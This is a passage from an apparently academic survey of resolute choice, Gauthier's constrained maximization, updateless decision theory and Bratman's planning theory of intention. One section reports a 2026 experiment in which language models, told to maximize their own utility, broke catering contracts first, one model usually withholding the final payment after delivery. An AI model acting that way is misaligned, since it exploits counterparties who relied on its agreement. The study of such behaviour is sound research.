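A resolute traveller ranks whole policies by their outcomes. Keeping the Amsterdam ticket for nothing is better than paying $3 to get it back, so she won't adopt the policy of accepting every offer. The same reasoning applies to the common ratio tree. If one policy leaves the agent richer than another whatever happens, and she prefers more money to less, she ranks the first higher at the start and, being resolute, doesn't abandon it later.

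McClennen's pragmatic argument is that a good way of choosing shouldn't leave an agent worse off, by her own preferences, than another way open to her. He argues that naive and sophisticated choice both leave her worse off in some trees, and that resolute choice doesn't. But when her planning and fresh rankings disagree, it's unclear which one should determine whether she is worse off. The $1 fee is a clear loss, since both rankings favor more money. But if nobody offers to remove the $3,000, the sophisticated chooser takes it when she gets the chance, which is a mistake according to her planning ranking, on which she should have gambled, but right according to her fresh ranking.

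McClennen seems to have accepted a limit of this kind. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek reports McClennen's view that resolute choice is superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best. Adrian Piper describes a similar later position in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*. On that position, the person must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it, partly on the grounds that planning saves resources she values at both times.

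The coffee break example in Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* is a test case for resolute choice. Before the break, a television viewer prefers watching one episode to watching none, and none to two. After one episode, she prefers two to one, and one to none. A sophisticated viewer foresees that she would go on to watch a second episode, so she watches none. A resolute viewer watches one and stops, which is better than watching none by both rankings. But the later ranking still puts two episodes first, so, as Thoma points out, no strategy is best by both. The agreement McClennen needs is therefore only that resolute choice is better than sophisticated choice. By the time the viewer has to stop, she can no longer choose to watch nothing, so preferring one episode to none doesn't obviously give her a reason to turn off the television.

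### Whether success is the right test

Verbeek doubts that we can show a way of choosing is rational by showing that it brings more success than others. He starts from David Velleman's argument that selecting a procedure for its success is itself a choice, and so relies on a procedure that still needs a defense. Verbeek doesn't find this decisive, because a pragmatist can answer that success is all the defense a procedure needs. He relies more on a comparison with belief. A belief can be rational but false if the evidence was misleading, and a lucky guess can be true without being rational. Similarly, a way of choosing might be rational and still bring less success than another.

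Gauthier, who shares McClennen's pragmatic approach, rejects the comparison between action and belief. A person can recognize that her life might go better if she held a certain belief, and still see that the evidence is against it. Verbeek's example is someone in Stalin's Russia who would be safer if she believed everything the party said. Gauthier argues that action is different, because someone who knew that her lottery ticket would win couldn't also think it irrational to buy it. Verbeek answers that beliefs aim at truth, so the right comparison is with someone who recognizes that a belief is true while her methods for finding the truth rule it out. That can't happen with sensible methods either, because they take account of what she has recognized.

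The comparison therefore holds, and so does Verbeek's claim that success doesn't prove a procedure rational and that a rational procedure needn't succeed. But he adds that nobody should follow a procedure she believes will fail. The sophisticated chooser who pays the $1 fee knows in advance that she'll have $1 less than if she had gambled without paying. Her only defense is that gambling without paying wasn't open to her.

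Verbeek also objects that sometimes there is no best outcome for the resolute agent to get. His example is an agent who doesn't know how likely three events are and wants to keep her largest possible regret small. Her regret in an event is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got from the other options.

| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 |
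| B | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 |

With all three options available, her largest possible regret is $8 for A, $9 for B and $10 for C, so she picks A. With only A and C available, it is $8 for A and $6 for C, so she picks C. Suppose she can take B at once or go on to choose between A and C. The naive chooser ends up with C, the sophisticated chooser with B and the resolute chooser with A. When she compares the options two at a time, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She therefore likes no option at least as much as every other, so these preferences don't support the impression that the resolute chooser has done best.

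This agent's ranking isn't "context free", because how it compares two options depends on what else is available. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction and sketch of the main argument*, McClennen identifies context freedom as an unstated part of the usual ordering principle. Verbeek concludes that any of the three ways of choosing can be rational, depending on the details of the case. His objection is strong for agents like this one, but it doesn't apply to the common ratio tree, where the agent can have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and still violate independence.

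### Separability as a demand of reason

Other critics defend separability directly. Hammond thought it almost tautological, and the common ratio tree shows why. When the agent reaches the choice, she no longer faces the 0.75 chance of getting nothing, and the $3,000 is just as good as it would be if she had been offered it without any earlier draw. It is hard to see why that draw should make her turn it down.

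The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that agents who violate independence face a further difficulty in sequential choices. Suppose that in a fresh choice the agent is indifferent between the 0.8 chance of $4,000 and a sure $2,800. At the later point, she wouldn't mind if someone replaced the first with the second, but at the start she would mind a good deal, since she prefers a 0.2 chance of $4,000 even to a 0.25 chance of $3,000. Replacing an option with one she values equally has made the whole tree worse. This is a problem for a sophisticated chooser. A resolute chooser can answer that her indifference in a fresh choice gives her no reason to value the two options equally inside the tree, and that to insist that it does is to assume separability.

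Isaac Levi, whom Verbeek counts among the defenders of sophisticated choice, held that a person controls only her present choice and can at most predict her later ones. On this view, no one can choose a policy unless a single act settles all of it.

A defender of expected utility can also explain the common ratio preferences without appealing to resoluteness. Perhaps getting nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 is worse than getting nothing because of a bad draw. Suppose the utilities of $4,000, $3,000 and nothing are 4, 3 and 0, but getting nothing after turning down a sure sum has utility −2. In the direct choice, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.8, which is less than 3. As simple lotteries, with no sure sum to turn down, the 0.2 chance of $4,000 is worth 0.8 and the 0.25 chance of $3,000 is worth 0.75, so one utility function fits both common preferences.

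In the tree, gambling includes the chance of turning down a sure sum and regretting it, so this agent values it at 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7 and plans to take the $3,000. She has no temptation to resist. She would still pay $1 to have the $3,000 removed, because she could then gamble without regret. She is needlessly $1 poorer only if we ignore the regret she pays to avoid. McClennen's argument therefore needs an agent who doesn't mind regret but still has the common ratio preferences.

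### Whether a rational agent can be resolute

In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), McClennen considers the objection that would defeat the pragmatic argument. Critics who accept separability say that an agent who reaches a later choice will always choose as she would if she faced it afresh. They think people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, so anyone who tries to be resolute will behave like a naive chooser. If so, the sophisticated chooser who pays the fee has no better option.

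This objection could be about reason or about psychology. Rabinowicz calls a plan performable if the agent has no reason to depart from it once she has started. Verbeek points out that the resolute plan fails this test only if separability determines her reasons. An agent who rejects separability may have no reason to depart from the plan, so it is circular to argue for separability by claiming that the plan isn't performable.

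Whether people can choose resolutely is an empirical question. Piper argues that resolute choice takes reason more than willpower. The agent has to remember how the option now tempting her compares with her original plan and with the precommitment she would otherwise have needed, and apply that ranking consistently over time. This makes resoluteness look like an ordinary ability, but it may also make it look too easy, since many people remember why they decided to watch only one episode and still watch the next.

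### What the resolute agent prefers

It is unclear whether the resolute agent still prefers the $3,000 when she turns it down. Lotito describes her as making a choice that she "disprefers", but also says that she values the options differently on arrival from how she would in a fresh choice, and these descriptions conflict. If she still prefers the $3,000, she acts against her preference. If her plan has changed how she ranks the options, she prefers the gamble and acts on that preference. McClennen's term "acceptable" covers both cases, since an agent could accept an option by preferring it or just by being ready to choose it.

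Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, takes resoluteness to be a willingness to keep to a plan that conflicts with one's present preferences. She treats preferences as comparative evaluations, which people's choices need not reflect because people also act from habit or carry out earlier plans without deliberating. It is therefore possible to choose against a preference, but it is harder to say whether doing so is rational. Andreou's worry is that a commitment seems redundant if one prefers the option anyway and irrational if one doesn't.

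Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, finds a conflict between using a theory of rationality to assess choices and using it to guide the person choosing. Resolute choice looks compelling from a perspective that can't guide action. Someone assessing the whole common ratio tree can see that gambling was the better policy, but the agent turning down the $3,000 has to decide from the point she has reached.

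Andreou tries to ease this conflict by distinguishing between judging things as wholes and judging them through time. She suggests that the verdicts on acts and on procedures agree as long as one judges both in the same way. The resolute agent can then defend gambling as part of a good whole. Her critic will ask why she should judge as a whole something that is already partly over, and Andreou's distinction alone doesn't give a reason to. The drawback of this reading is therefore that rational people sometimes choose what they prefer less. For expected-utility theory, it also means that the agent's choice depends on her intention as well as on her preferences when she reaches the choice.

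The other reading avoids this problem by letting the plan shape the agent's preference. On arrival, she prefers to gamble because the gamble belongs to the policy she adopted, although she would prefer the $3,000 in a fresh choice between the same options. An intention then looks like a primitive policy preference, and an observer could detect it by offering her the same choice with and without the history.

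But this reading has trouble with temptation. Resolute choice was supposed to describe the viewer who turns off the television while badly wanting another episode, and on this reading she doesn't prefer another episode. Thoma's objection also applies, since the resolution adds nothing if what the viewer values on the whole hasn't changed.

The preference may not have to be primitive, either. Machina's agent still counts the risks she has already run. When she reaches the choice, she compares a 0.2 chance of $4,000 with a 0.25 chance of $3,000, and gambles. Her preference follows from the value of whole lotteries, including the parts that didn't happen. Lotito treats her and McClennen's agent as the same kind, but they seem to differ when they reach the choice without having made a plan. Machina's agent gambles anyway, whereas McClennen's takes the $3,000 if resoluteness requires an actual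 resolution.

A note in McClennen's book, which Piper quotes, removes even this difference. He allows that an agent who never resolved anything may consider what she would have resolved if she had thought about it earlier. His formal conditions also compare the continuations she accepts on arrival with the policies she found acceptable at the start, regardless of which policy she adopted. If two policies tied for best, the conditions let her switch between them, as Broome's Abraham did. As a formal theory, resolute choice ranks policies from an earlier standpoint, and whether the agent has actually decided on one plays no role.

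Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes this idea further. An updateless agent always follows the policy that was best by its original beliefs, and what it later learns affects its actions only as that policy directs. In the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. After seeing tails, an agent that considers only future outcomes keeps its money. The updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Unlike the agents McClennen had in mind, an updateless agent can satisfy independence, and in ordinary trees it then behaves like an agent that updates its beliefs. The two differ only when the policy affects what the agent will encounter, as it does here through the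 prediction. The updateless agent pays even if it first hears of the predictor after the coin lands, so it doesn't need to have formed an intention.

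## Gauthier's constrained maximization and his later theory of plans

The predictor in the coin-toss example rewards an agent for what it would have done. People do something similar, though less reliably, when they share work, lend money or sign contracts with those they expect to keep their side of the bargain. A person's plans can therefore change what others offer him. The proof that an expected-utility maximizer never gains by leaving its best policy doesn't cover these cases. David Gauthier built a theory of rational choice around them in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), then revised it in the 1990s.

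### When it pays to be a cooperator

Chapter VI of the book concerns the prisoner's dilemma. Two people agree to cooperate, and then each separately chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets u″, and if both defect, each gets u′, which is smaller. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so if both choose on that basis, each gets u′ instead of u″.

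Gauthier calls someone who always defects here a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people he expects to keep them too, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not perfectly.

Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, there is a probability q that he mistakes the other for a cooperator while the other reads him correctly. He then gets 0 and the other gets 1. All other meetings end in mutual defection. The expected payoffs are

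EU(constrained) = u′ + r·p·(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)·q·u′

EU(straightforward) = u′ + r·q·(1 − u′)

Both start from u′. The constrained maximizer adds what he gains by cooperating with his own kind and subtracts what he loses to exploiters, while the straightforward maximizer adds what he gains by exploiting. The first payoff is larger when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)·u′/[r·(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting a cooperator relative to the gain from cooperation. The second is the loss from meeting exploiters, which grows as cooperators become rarer.

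If u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. In an evenly divided population (r = 1/2), constrained maximization does better only if p is more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a constrained maximizer has an expected utility of 0.433 and a straightforward maximizer 0.4. If q rises to 0.3, the figures are 0.417 and 0.433, so the straightforward maximizer does better.

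The first term is always greater than 1, so constrained maximization can't have the higher expected utility unless cooperators recognize each other more often than exploiters fool them. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, more than a third of the population must also have the disposition already, and if only a tenth have it, p must be more than eleven times q. So the argument gives someone surrounded by straightforward maximizers little reason to become a constrained maximizer, and a very good liar may have little reason to do so in any population.

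### From having the disposition to acting on it

Even when the condition holds, defecting still has higher expected utility at the moment of action. Gauthier nevertheless holds that a constrained maximizer acts rationally when he cooperates. He assumes that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, then so are the choices that express them. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle.

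Derek Parfit had already argued against inferences of this kind. In an example he took from Thomas Schelling, a man about to be threatened takes a drug that makes him behave randomly for a while, so that threatening him is pointless. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence isn't. As Darwall points out, Gauthier can accept this, because the drugged man isn't following any principle, and the Inheritance Principle covers only dispositions to choose according to a principle.

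Parfit's other objection, which he credits to Shelly Kagan, is harder to answer. Gauthier seems to use straightforward maximization to select the best disposition. If that theory is correct, constrained maximization is incorrect, however much utility an agent gains by adopting it. If straightforward maximization is incorrect, it doesn't matter which disposition is best by its standard.

Darwall finds a reading that avoids this problem. On this reading, Gauthier starts with an account of the rational person and defines rational action as whatever that person would do, so he doesn't need a prior theory of rational action to select the disposition. But Gauthier also defines the rational person as the one whose dispositions bring her the most utility. Darwall asks why, if utility is the test for persons, it isn't also the test for acts. Parfit would apply the test to each separately and accept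 that it is sometimes rational to be disposed to act irrationally.

### The two farmers

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, starts from how a person deliberates. He assumes the person wants his life to go as well as possible. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it serves that aim best, counting both the actions it leads to and the actions it makes possible. An action is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

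Gauthier adapts an example from David Hume to show what deliberation can make possible. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbor's will be ready in two weeks. Suppose that harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, exchanging help is worth 8, and getting help without returning it is worth 10. He is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he does not care about his neighbor. She will help him only if she expects him to help her in return, and she is a good judge of sincerity while he is a bad liar.

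If the farmer always does what is best from that point on, he won't return the help. He knows this, so he can't sincerely tell her that he will, and he harvests alone. He could do better by giving a sincere assurance and keeping it. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be worth 10, but he can't choose that plan, because an assurance he plans to break isn't sincere.

One might reply that the farmer can have good reason to help when he gives the assurance and better reason not to help later. Gauthier answers that the farmer can foresee the later reason, so his assurance is insincere from the start. One might also reply that the farmer should make himself irrational by coming to believe falsely that he'll have reason to help. Gauthier concedes that this is consistent, but he prefers a theory on which a rational person doesn't have to make himself irrational.

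### Better off than never having committed

Some commitments are foolish, and a rational person should drop them. Gauthier compares two expectations: how well the person's life will go if he makes the best choice that fits his commitment, and how well it would have gone had he never made a commitment of that sort. If the first is at least as good as the second, he should keep the commitment. Otherwise he should do whatever is now best.

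The farmer passes this test because returning the help leaves him with 8, whereas without the assurance he would have had 5. Someone who promises to meet a friend for a trivial reason, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, fails the test, so he may stay away. A buyer who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 must still pay if the object is worth $100 to the buyer. He could have made a better offer, but he is no worse off than if he had made none. Gauthier also applies the test to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a million dollars by intending tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make her ill for a day. He thinks she should drink it.

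Gauthier's test changes very little for plans that affect nobody else. Suppose the traveller who decided on Monday to take the Friday train finds that a new bus is better. If she had never made that decision, she would take the bus. Keeping to the train would therefore leave her worse off than if she had not decided, so she may switch. Under Gauthier's test, a plan overrides her present preferences only if having the plan has already benefited her.

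### Why costly threats fail the test

In *Morals by Agreement* and his earlier papers, Gauthier had also defended deterrence. He argued that if it is advantageous to adopt a sincere intention to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. The 1994 test led him to withdraw this defense.

Gauthier's example is a lane that two farms share. The nearer farmer would maintain it alone if he had to, so his neighbor plans to stop contributing. He could threaten to let the lane decay. Say that shared maintenance is worth 10 to him, maintaining it alone 7 and a ruined lane 0, and that the threat has a 0.9 chance of working. Making the threat, and carrying it out if it fails, then has an expected value of 9. But if it does fail, carrying it out leaves him with 0, and he would have had 7 without the threat. Carrying it out is therefore irrational. He can foresee this, so he can't sincerely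 make the threat.

Gauthier explains the difference by what the agent has learned by the time he must act. When the farmer is due to return the help, he has learned only that his assurance worked. When he is due to ruin the lane, he has learned that his threat failed, and carrying it out would mean ignoring that.

This reasoning also rules out some assurances that seem worth giving. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that exchanging help will turn out to be worth 0 to the farmer instead of 8. Assuring his neighbor is still worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him in expectation, compared with 5 for harvesting alone. But if the exchange turns out to be worth 0, the test would not require him to help, so he can sincerely promise help only on condition that it turns out to be worth 8. In Gauthier's example the neighbor gets 10 from an exchange, 0 if she helps and gets nothing back, and 9 by harvesting alone. The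 conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, so she declines it.

Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to general policies. If the farmer expects to make ten such deals with different neighbors and the first one goes badly, keeping it leaves him 5 worse off than harvesting alone. But the other nine are worth 6.4 each on average, so the policy is worth 57.6 in total, compared with 50 if he always harvested alone. A firm can likewise follow a policy of retaliating against price cuts, even when one retaliation loses money. But no policy passes the test if it includes a threat so terrible that carrying it out once would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

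### Comparison with resolute choice

McClennen discussed Gauthier's theory in a 1988 paper, *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. Resolute choice is close to constrained maximization. A resolute farmer would rank whole policies, adopt the exchange of help and carry it out, without first selecting a disposition. Like Gauthier's farmer, he gives up separability.

These views differ when a commitment turns out badly. A farmer who carries out the policy that was best at the start would threaten to abandon the lane and do so if the threat failed. McClennen's later view, on which the earlier and later selves must agree on what is best, would probably rule this out. Gauthier's test rules it out unless the threat belongs to a policy that benefits the farmer overall. An updateless agent that has seen the predictor's coin land tails would pay the $100, but an agent using Gauthier's test would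 keep the money, because paying would leave it worse off than if it had never been willing to pay.

Another difference is that Gauthier's farmer must have committed himself. If the neighbor helps him unasked, he has given no assurance, so he may leave for Florida without helping her. For McClennen's formal conditions and for the updateless agent, it doesn't matter whether the agent has made a commitment.

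### Whether the commitment lasts

MacIntosh argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that neither of Gauthier's theories would lead the farmer to return the help. The farmer adopts a cooperative way of deliberating because it serves his aims. But once the neighbor had helped, this way of deliberating could do nothing more for him, and straightforward maximization would serve his unchanged aims better. He would therefore revert to it and not return the help. The neighbor foresees this and so doesn't help him in the first place.

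Gauthier suggested in correspondence that an agent who reverts in this way never had the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that any way of deliberating that leaves the agent's aims unchanged will have the same problem.

Making the disposition irrevocable would prevent the farmer from reverting, but it is then doubtful that he chooses to help. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses Howard Sobel's version of this idea, that a person might bind herself by sheer will, as if she had handcuffed herself to the stove to avoid answering the door. Mintoff replies that this isn't an intention, because she may still badly want to open the door, can't reconsider even if she discovers a serious mistake, and doesn't make further plans on the basis of being unable to move. Her later behavior isn't irrational, but only because it isn't an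 action.

Mintoff adopts Bratman's description of ordinary intentions, on which they tend to persist without reconsideration, although relevant new information can lead the agent to reconsider. This suggests an answer to MacIntosh. The farmer expected his neighbor's help when he gave his assurance, so the help isn't new information and gives him no occasion to reconsider. But if he does reconsider, he still needs a reason to help in return. Mintoff thinks the most promising remaining view is that intentions can themselves supply reasons. He counts Gauthier's theory as a view of this kind and leaves its defense to later work.

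### Changing the preferences instead

MacIntosh applies his 1991 remedy of changing one's preferences. Before giving the assurance, the farmer should come to care about keeping it, so that returning the help is worth more to him than the 10 he would get by leaving. He then has no reason to revert, because reverting would be a loss by his new preferences.

The proposal covers threats too. MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier's 1994 theory is wrong to rule them out, because following it means accepting a near-certain attack to avoid a small chance of something worse. He holds that if the leader of a nuclear power can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, the leader should come to prefer retaliating if attacked. If deterrence fails, the leader then wants to add to the destruction, even though the leader's preferences changed in order to minimize harm. MacIntosh accepts this,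 but many people will see it as a reason to prefer Gauthier's test.

MacIntosh also argues that the 1994 theory gives contradictory advice. Someone could prevent an attack by arranging to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. The theory favors this arrangement because it prevents the attack, but counts the resulting intention as irrational. This objection seems weaker, because causing oneself to have an irrational intention is a separate act from forming one. Schelling's drug example has the same structure, and a person can take the drug and admit without contradiction that the resulting behavior will be irrational.

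MacIntosh's proposal has a clear advantage over Gauthier's for representing plans, because it explains the farmer's behavior using only preferences and the usual rule of maximizing. Its disadvantage is that the farmer must actually acquire the new preference, whereas Gauthier's farmer can keep his word while still wanting to go to Florida.

### Is rational choice theory self-defeating?

The farmers' example is part of a general complaint that people who follow rational choice theory satisfy their preferences less well than they would by following some other theory. Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, defends rational choice theory against this complaint. He calls an intention anomalous if carrying it out is part of the best course of action over the whole problem but is no longer best from some later point onward. The farmer's intention to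 return the help is anomalous.

"Globalists" such as Gauthier and McClennen hold that it is always rational to form such intentions, and "localists" such as Kavka hold that it never is. Fumagalli thinks it can be rational, depending on how much control the agent has over her intentions. His main argument uses a variant of the toxin puzzle in which the person wins the million by intending to give back one dollar of it. He thinks it absurd to say that she can't rationally form this intention just because keeping the dollar would pay slightly more.

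Fumagalli replies to four objections:

- *Only the future is under the agent's control.* He answers that agents who look only ahead often end up with less, even by their own preferences.
- *Intending something can't create a reason to do it.* He answers that the reason comes from the benefits of the whole course of action, though it isn't always strong enough.
- *Real people can't form anomalous intentions at will.* He answers that this limits what people can do and doesn't make the intention irrational. If the prize is large enough, it can be rational to try even with a small chance of success.
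- *Keeping track of earlier choices is too much work.* He answers that the benefits sometimes exceed the effort.

The dollar example is persuasive about forming the intention but less so about paying, because the million is safe by then and a localist can say that its size no longer matters. Fumagalli fairly answers that this assumes the localist view of rationality, but his answer doesn't settle the disagreement. His defense of rational choice theory also concedes much of what Gauthier wanted, because he agrees that an action can be rational without being best from that point on. Gauthier presented this as a correction to the theory, whereas Fumagalli counts it as part of the theory. His defense therefore doesn't work for versions that include the localist rule, such as Hammond's.

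Gauthier doubts that any theory can avoid the problem entirely. A person who carries out every threat that was once advantageous to make will sometimes knowingly bring about disaster, and a person who won't do so can't make some threats that would have saved him. Because a person's expectations change over time, no way of deliberating looks best to him at every point in his life.

### Contracts between AI agents

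In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument to justify keeping contracts between AI agents. One party decides whether to accept a contract, and the other then complies or exploits it. The argument requires that both parties do better with compliance than with no deal, that the accepting party does better with no deal than with exploitation, and that it knows the other's plan before it accepts. A resolute agent then plans to comply, because a plan to exploit would lead to rejection. The third condition is the extreme case of Gauthier's translucency, with p at 1 and q at 0.

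The argument fails for small breaches, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the farmer plans to do most of the work he promised, which leaves his neighbor with 9.5. She gets 9 by harvesting alone, so she accepts even though she can see his plan, and he does better than he would by helping fully. Gauthier's constrained maximizer wouldn't accept terms that fell well short of fair ones, but justifying that refusal requires a separate argument for fairness.

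Sajja and colleagues also consider agents that comply only while the other side does. This deters early breaches but not late ones, since a supplier who has delivered everything has nothing left to withhold when the customer skips the last payment. A supplier that can see the plan in advance can refuse the contract, but it has reason to do so only if the breach would leave it worse off than no deal. Sajja and colleagues think agents will need repeated dealings or other institutions for breaches that are both small and late.

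Their experiments gave three language models catering contracts to carry out over eleven weeks, with instructions to maximize their own utility. The other party was a program that complied as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. It averaged 366 units of utility, compared with 344 for a programmed customer that complied. As suppliers, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 42% of games. Prompts that forbade breaking the contract first or described repeated dealings cut defection to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but also reduced utility.

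The program had no access to a model's plan and couldn't refuse the contract, so these games don't test the resolute-choice argument. They fit Gauthier's view of opaque agents, who do better by defecting.

### A different rule for ordinary preferences

When the farmer returns the help, he still believes that his life would go better if he didn't. He also ranks whole policies in the ordinary way, by their outcomes. He prefers keeping a sincere assurance, which is worth 8 to him, to giving none, which is worth 5. But he acts on these preferences in an unusual way. At the later point he considers only the actions that fit his commitment, provided that the commitment has left him better off.

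Darwall suggests that a strong enough preference for keeping agreements would win other people's cooperation just as well, without a new theory of rationality. He adds that this works only if rationality means satisfying one's present preferences. If it means making one's life go best over time, as in Gauthier's 1994 version, the farmer might prefer to keep his word and still have most reason to break it.

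A fixed preference for keeping one's word would also lead to different behavior. Suppose returning the help costs the farmer 4 units. He is left with 6, more than the 5 he would have had by harvesting alone, so he helps. If harvesting alone had been worth 7, he wouldn't help. A farmer who values keeping his word at a fixed 4.5 units would help in both cases, because the cost is 4 either way.

One can remove the difference by giving the farmer a preference for keeping agreements in exactly the cases where Gauthier's rule requires it. An observer could then describe him as an expected-utility maximizer with a history-based utility function. But to write that function down, the observer would first have to compare the farmer's life with what it would have been like without the assurance, as Gauthier's rule already requires.

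## Bratman's view that intentions are a separate state

Gauthier's farmer doesn't weigh leaving for Florida against returning his neighbor's help, because his commitment has already ruled out leaving. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) argues that ordinary intentions work similarly, including those that involve no agreement with anyone. On his planning theory, an intention is a distinct state of mind with its own norms, not a kind of desire or belief.

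In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman starts with an intention to fly home on Sunday and asks what it does before Sunday, whereas Davidson, like many philosophers, had started from action. Bratman gives two reasons for having such intentions. People often have too little time to think when they need to act, so it helps to have decided earlier. They also need to coordinate, both with other people and among their own activities.

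### How intentions differ from desires and policies

When Bratman decides to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, his plan is partial, because he hasn't yet settled when to leave his hotel or how to get to the airport. In a footnote to Bratman (1984), *Two Faces of Intention*, he suggests that one might describe a plan as a partial function from circumstances to actions. Such a function gives an action for only some circumstances, whereas a policy gives an action for all of them. If one replaced his plan with the set of all policies on which he flies home on Sunday, he would have nothing left to work out, because each policy in that set already includes a way of getting to the airport.

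His plan does leave open how he will get to the airport. Bratman's norm of means-end coherence, which resembles Broome's requirement to intend the necessary means, requires him to decide this by the last possible moment. Desires carry no such requirement. A person may want for years to see Rome, know that this would take a plane ticket, and never look at fares.

Plans also have levels. In one of Bratman's later examples, a student who plans to earn a law degree switches from criminal law to tort law. Her larger plan still guides what she does, although she has dropped part of it. A policy for her whole education would be a different policy after the switch.

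Intentions must also be consistent with each other and with what the agent believes. Bratman can want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper, knowing that he can't do both, but he would be irrational to intend both. His best-known example is a pair of video games, each with a target that is hard to hit. He plays one with each hand and gets a reward for hitting either target, but both machines shut down if he is about to hit both at once. Suppose each shot independently has a 0.3 chance of success. Aiming at one target wins the reward with probability 0.3, and aiming at both wins it with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so he should aim at both. But he knows that he can't hit both, so he can't rationally intend to hit the first target and also intend to hit the second. Since he has no more reason to intend one than the other, Bratman concludes that he intends neither, even if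 he hits one intentionally.

A reductionist can reply that the player intends to carry out the best policy, shooting at both targets, and that a single policy can't conflict with itself. This reply is fair for this case, but if every intention were part of one preferred policy, nobody could have inconsistent intentions, and people do, for example when they accept two dinner invitations for the same evening.

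An existing intention also filters out options that conflict with it. Bratman could take an afternoon limousine to the airport, but he plans to meet an old friend then. He therefore drops the limousine and compares only the cab and the bus. Suppose the limousine is worth 9 to him, the cab 6, the bus 5, and seeing his friend another 2. Someone who compared every option would cancel the meeting, because 9 is more than 6 + 2. Bratman takes the cab and ends up 1 unit worse off, but has much less to think about. If seeing his friend were worth 4, he would lose nothing. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) includes the filter in a design for artificial agents, together with a mechanism for overriding it.

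Finally, an intention normally controls what the agent does when the time comes. This separates intentions from desires less clearly than the other features do, because a strong enough desire also leads to action. Sinhababu counts this control among the facts that his desire-belief account has to explain.

### When to reconsider

Plans are useful as a filter on options only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering them. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given present information, with no force once the information changes. Bratman thinks this leaves out the effort of reconsidering. Suppose someone has chosen a play over a piano concert, and learns on the way to the theater that he could also hear a string quartet. If he stopped to think it over, he might rightly choose the quartet. But if the quartet would be better by 1 unit, and working out how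 to get there and what else to rearrange would make him worse off by 2, he does better to see the play. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably have given up after thinking again.

An agent usually can't calculate whether reconsidering an intention is worth the trouble, because the calculation also takes time. People rely on habits that make them notice some changes and ignore others. Bratman judges these habits by how well they help the agent get what she rationally wants in the long run. They should lead her to reconsider mostly when it is worthwhile, and they should make her reliable. Friends will more readily go out of their way to meet her for lunch if she doesn't cancel whenever something slightly better comes up. If her habits are good enough, and she was reasonable to form the intention, she is reasonable to act on it.

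This justification seems open to a well-known objection. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused utilitarians of "rule-worship" if they keep to a useful rule when breaking it would clearly do more good, and the same charge seems to apply to an agent who keeps to a plan only because her habits are useful. Bratman answers that his theory covers only cases where the habits decide whether she reconsiders. If it is obvious to her that she would do better to drop the plan, even after allowing for the time and effort of rethinking it, she must reconsider, unless she has some reason to distrust her own judgment.

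McClennen thought that Bratman's argument should also support drinking Kavka's toxin. If good habits can include those that help a person coordinate with her future self, they can include the habit of drinking the toxin, because someone who will drink it gets the million dollars. Bratman replies that by the afternoon it is obvious that drinking would be silly, so the habits no longer apply. This reply works well if the habits are justified by the time they save, since ignoring what is already obvious saves no thought. But McClennen was appealing to the benefits of being reliable, and there the reply is less clearly suited. If someone values having lunch with a friend because she always turns up, it matters that she turns up even when it is obvious that she would rather not.

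### The no-regret condition

Temptation makes this restriction awkward. Someone who values working after dinner adopts a policy of drinking one glass of wine. Halfway through dinner, she prefers to have a second glass, just this once, so she apparently has to reconsider and drink it. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, grants that her policy has only a presumption in its favor, which her present preference would normally override. Keeping to the policy regardless would be "policy worship". But she knows that she would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. Because planners identify with how they will see things later, he thinks this expected regret and gladness can take away her present preference's usual authority and leave the presumption in place.

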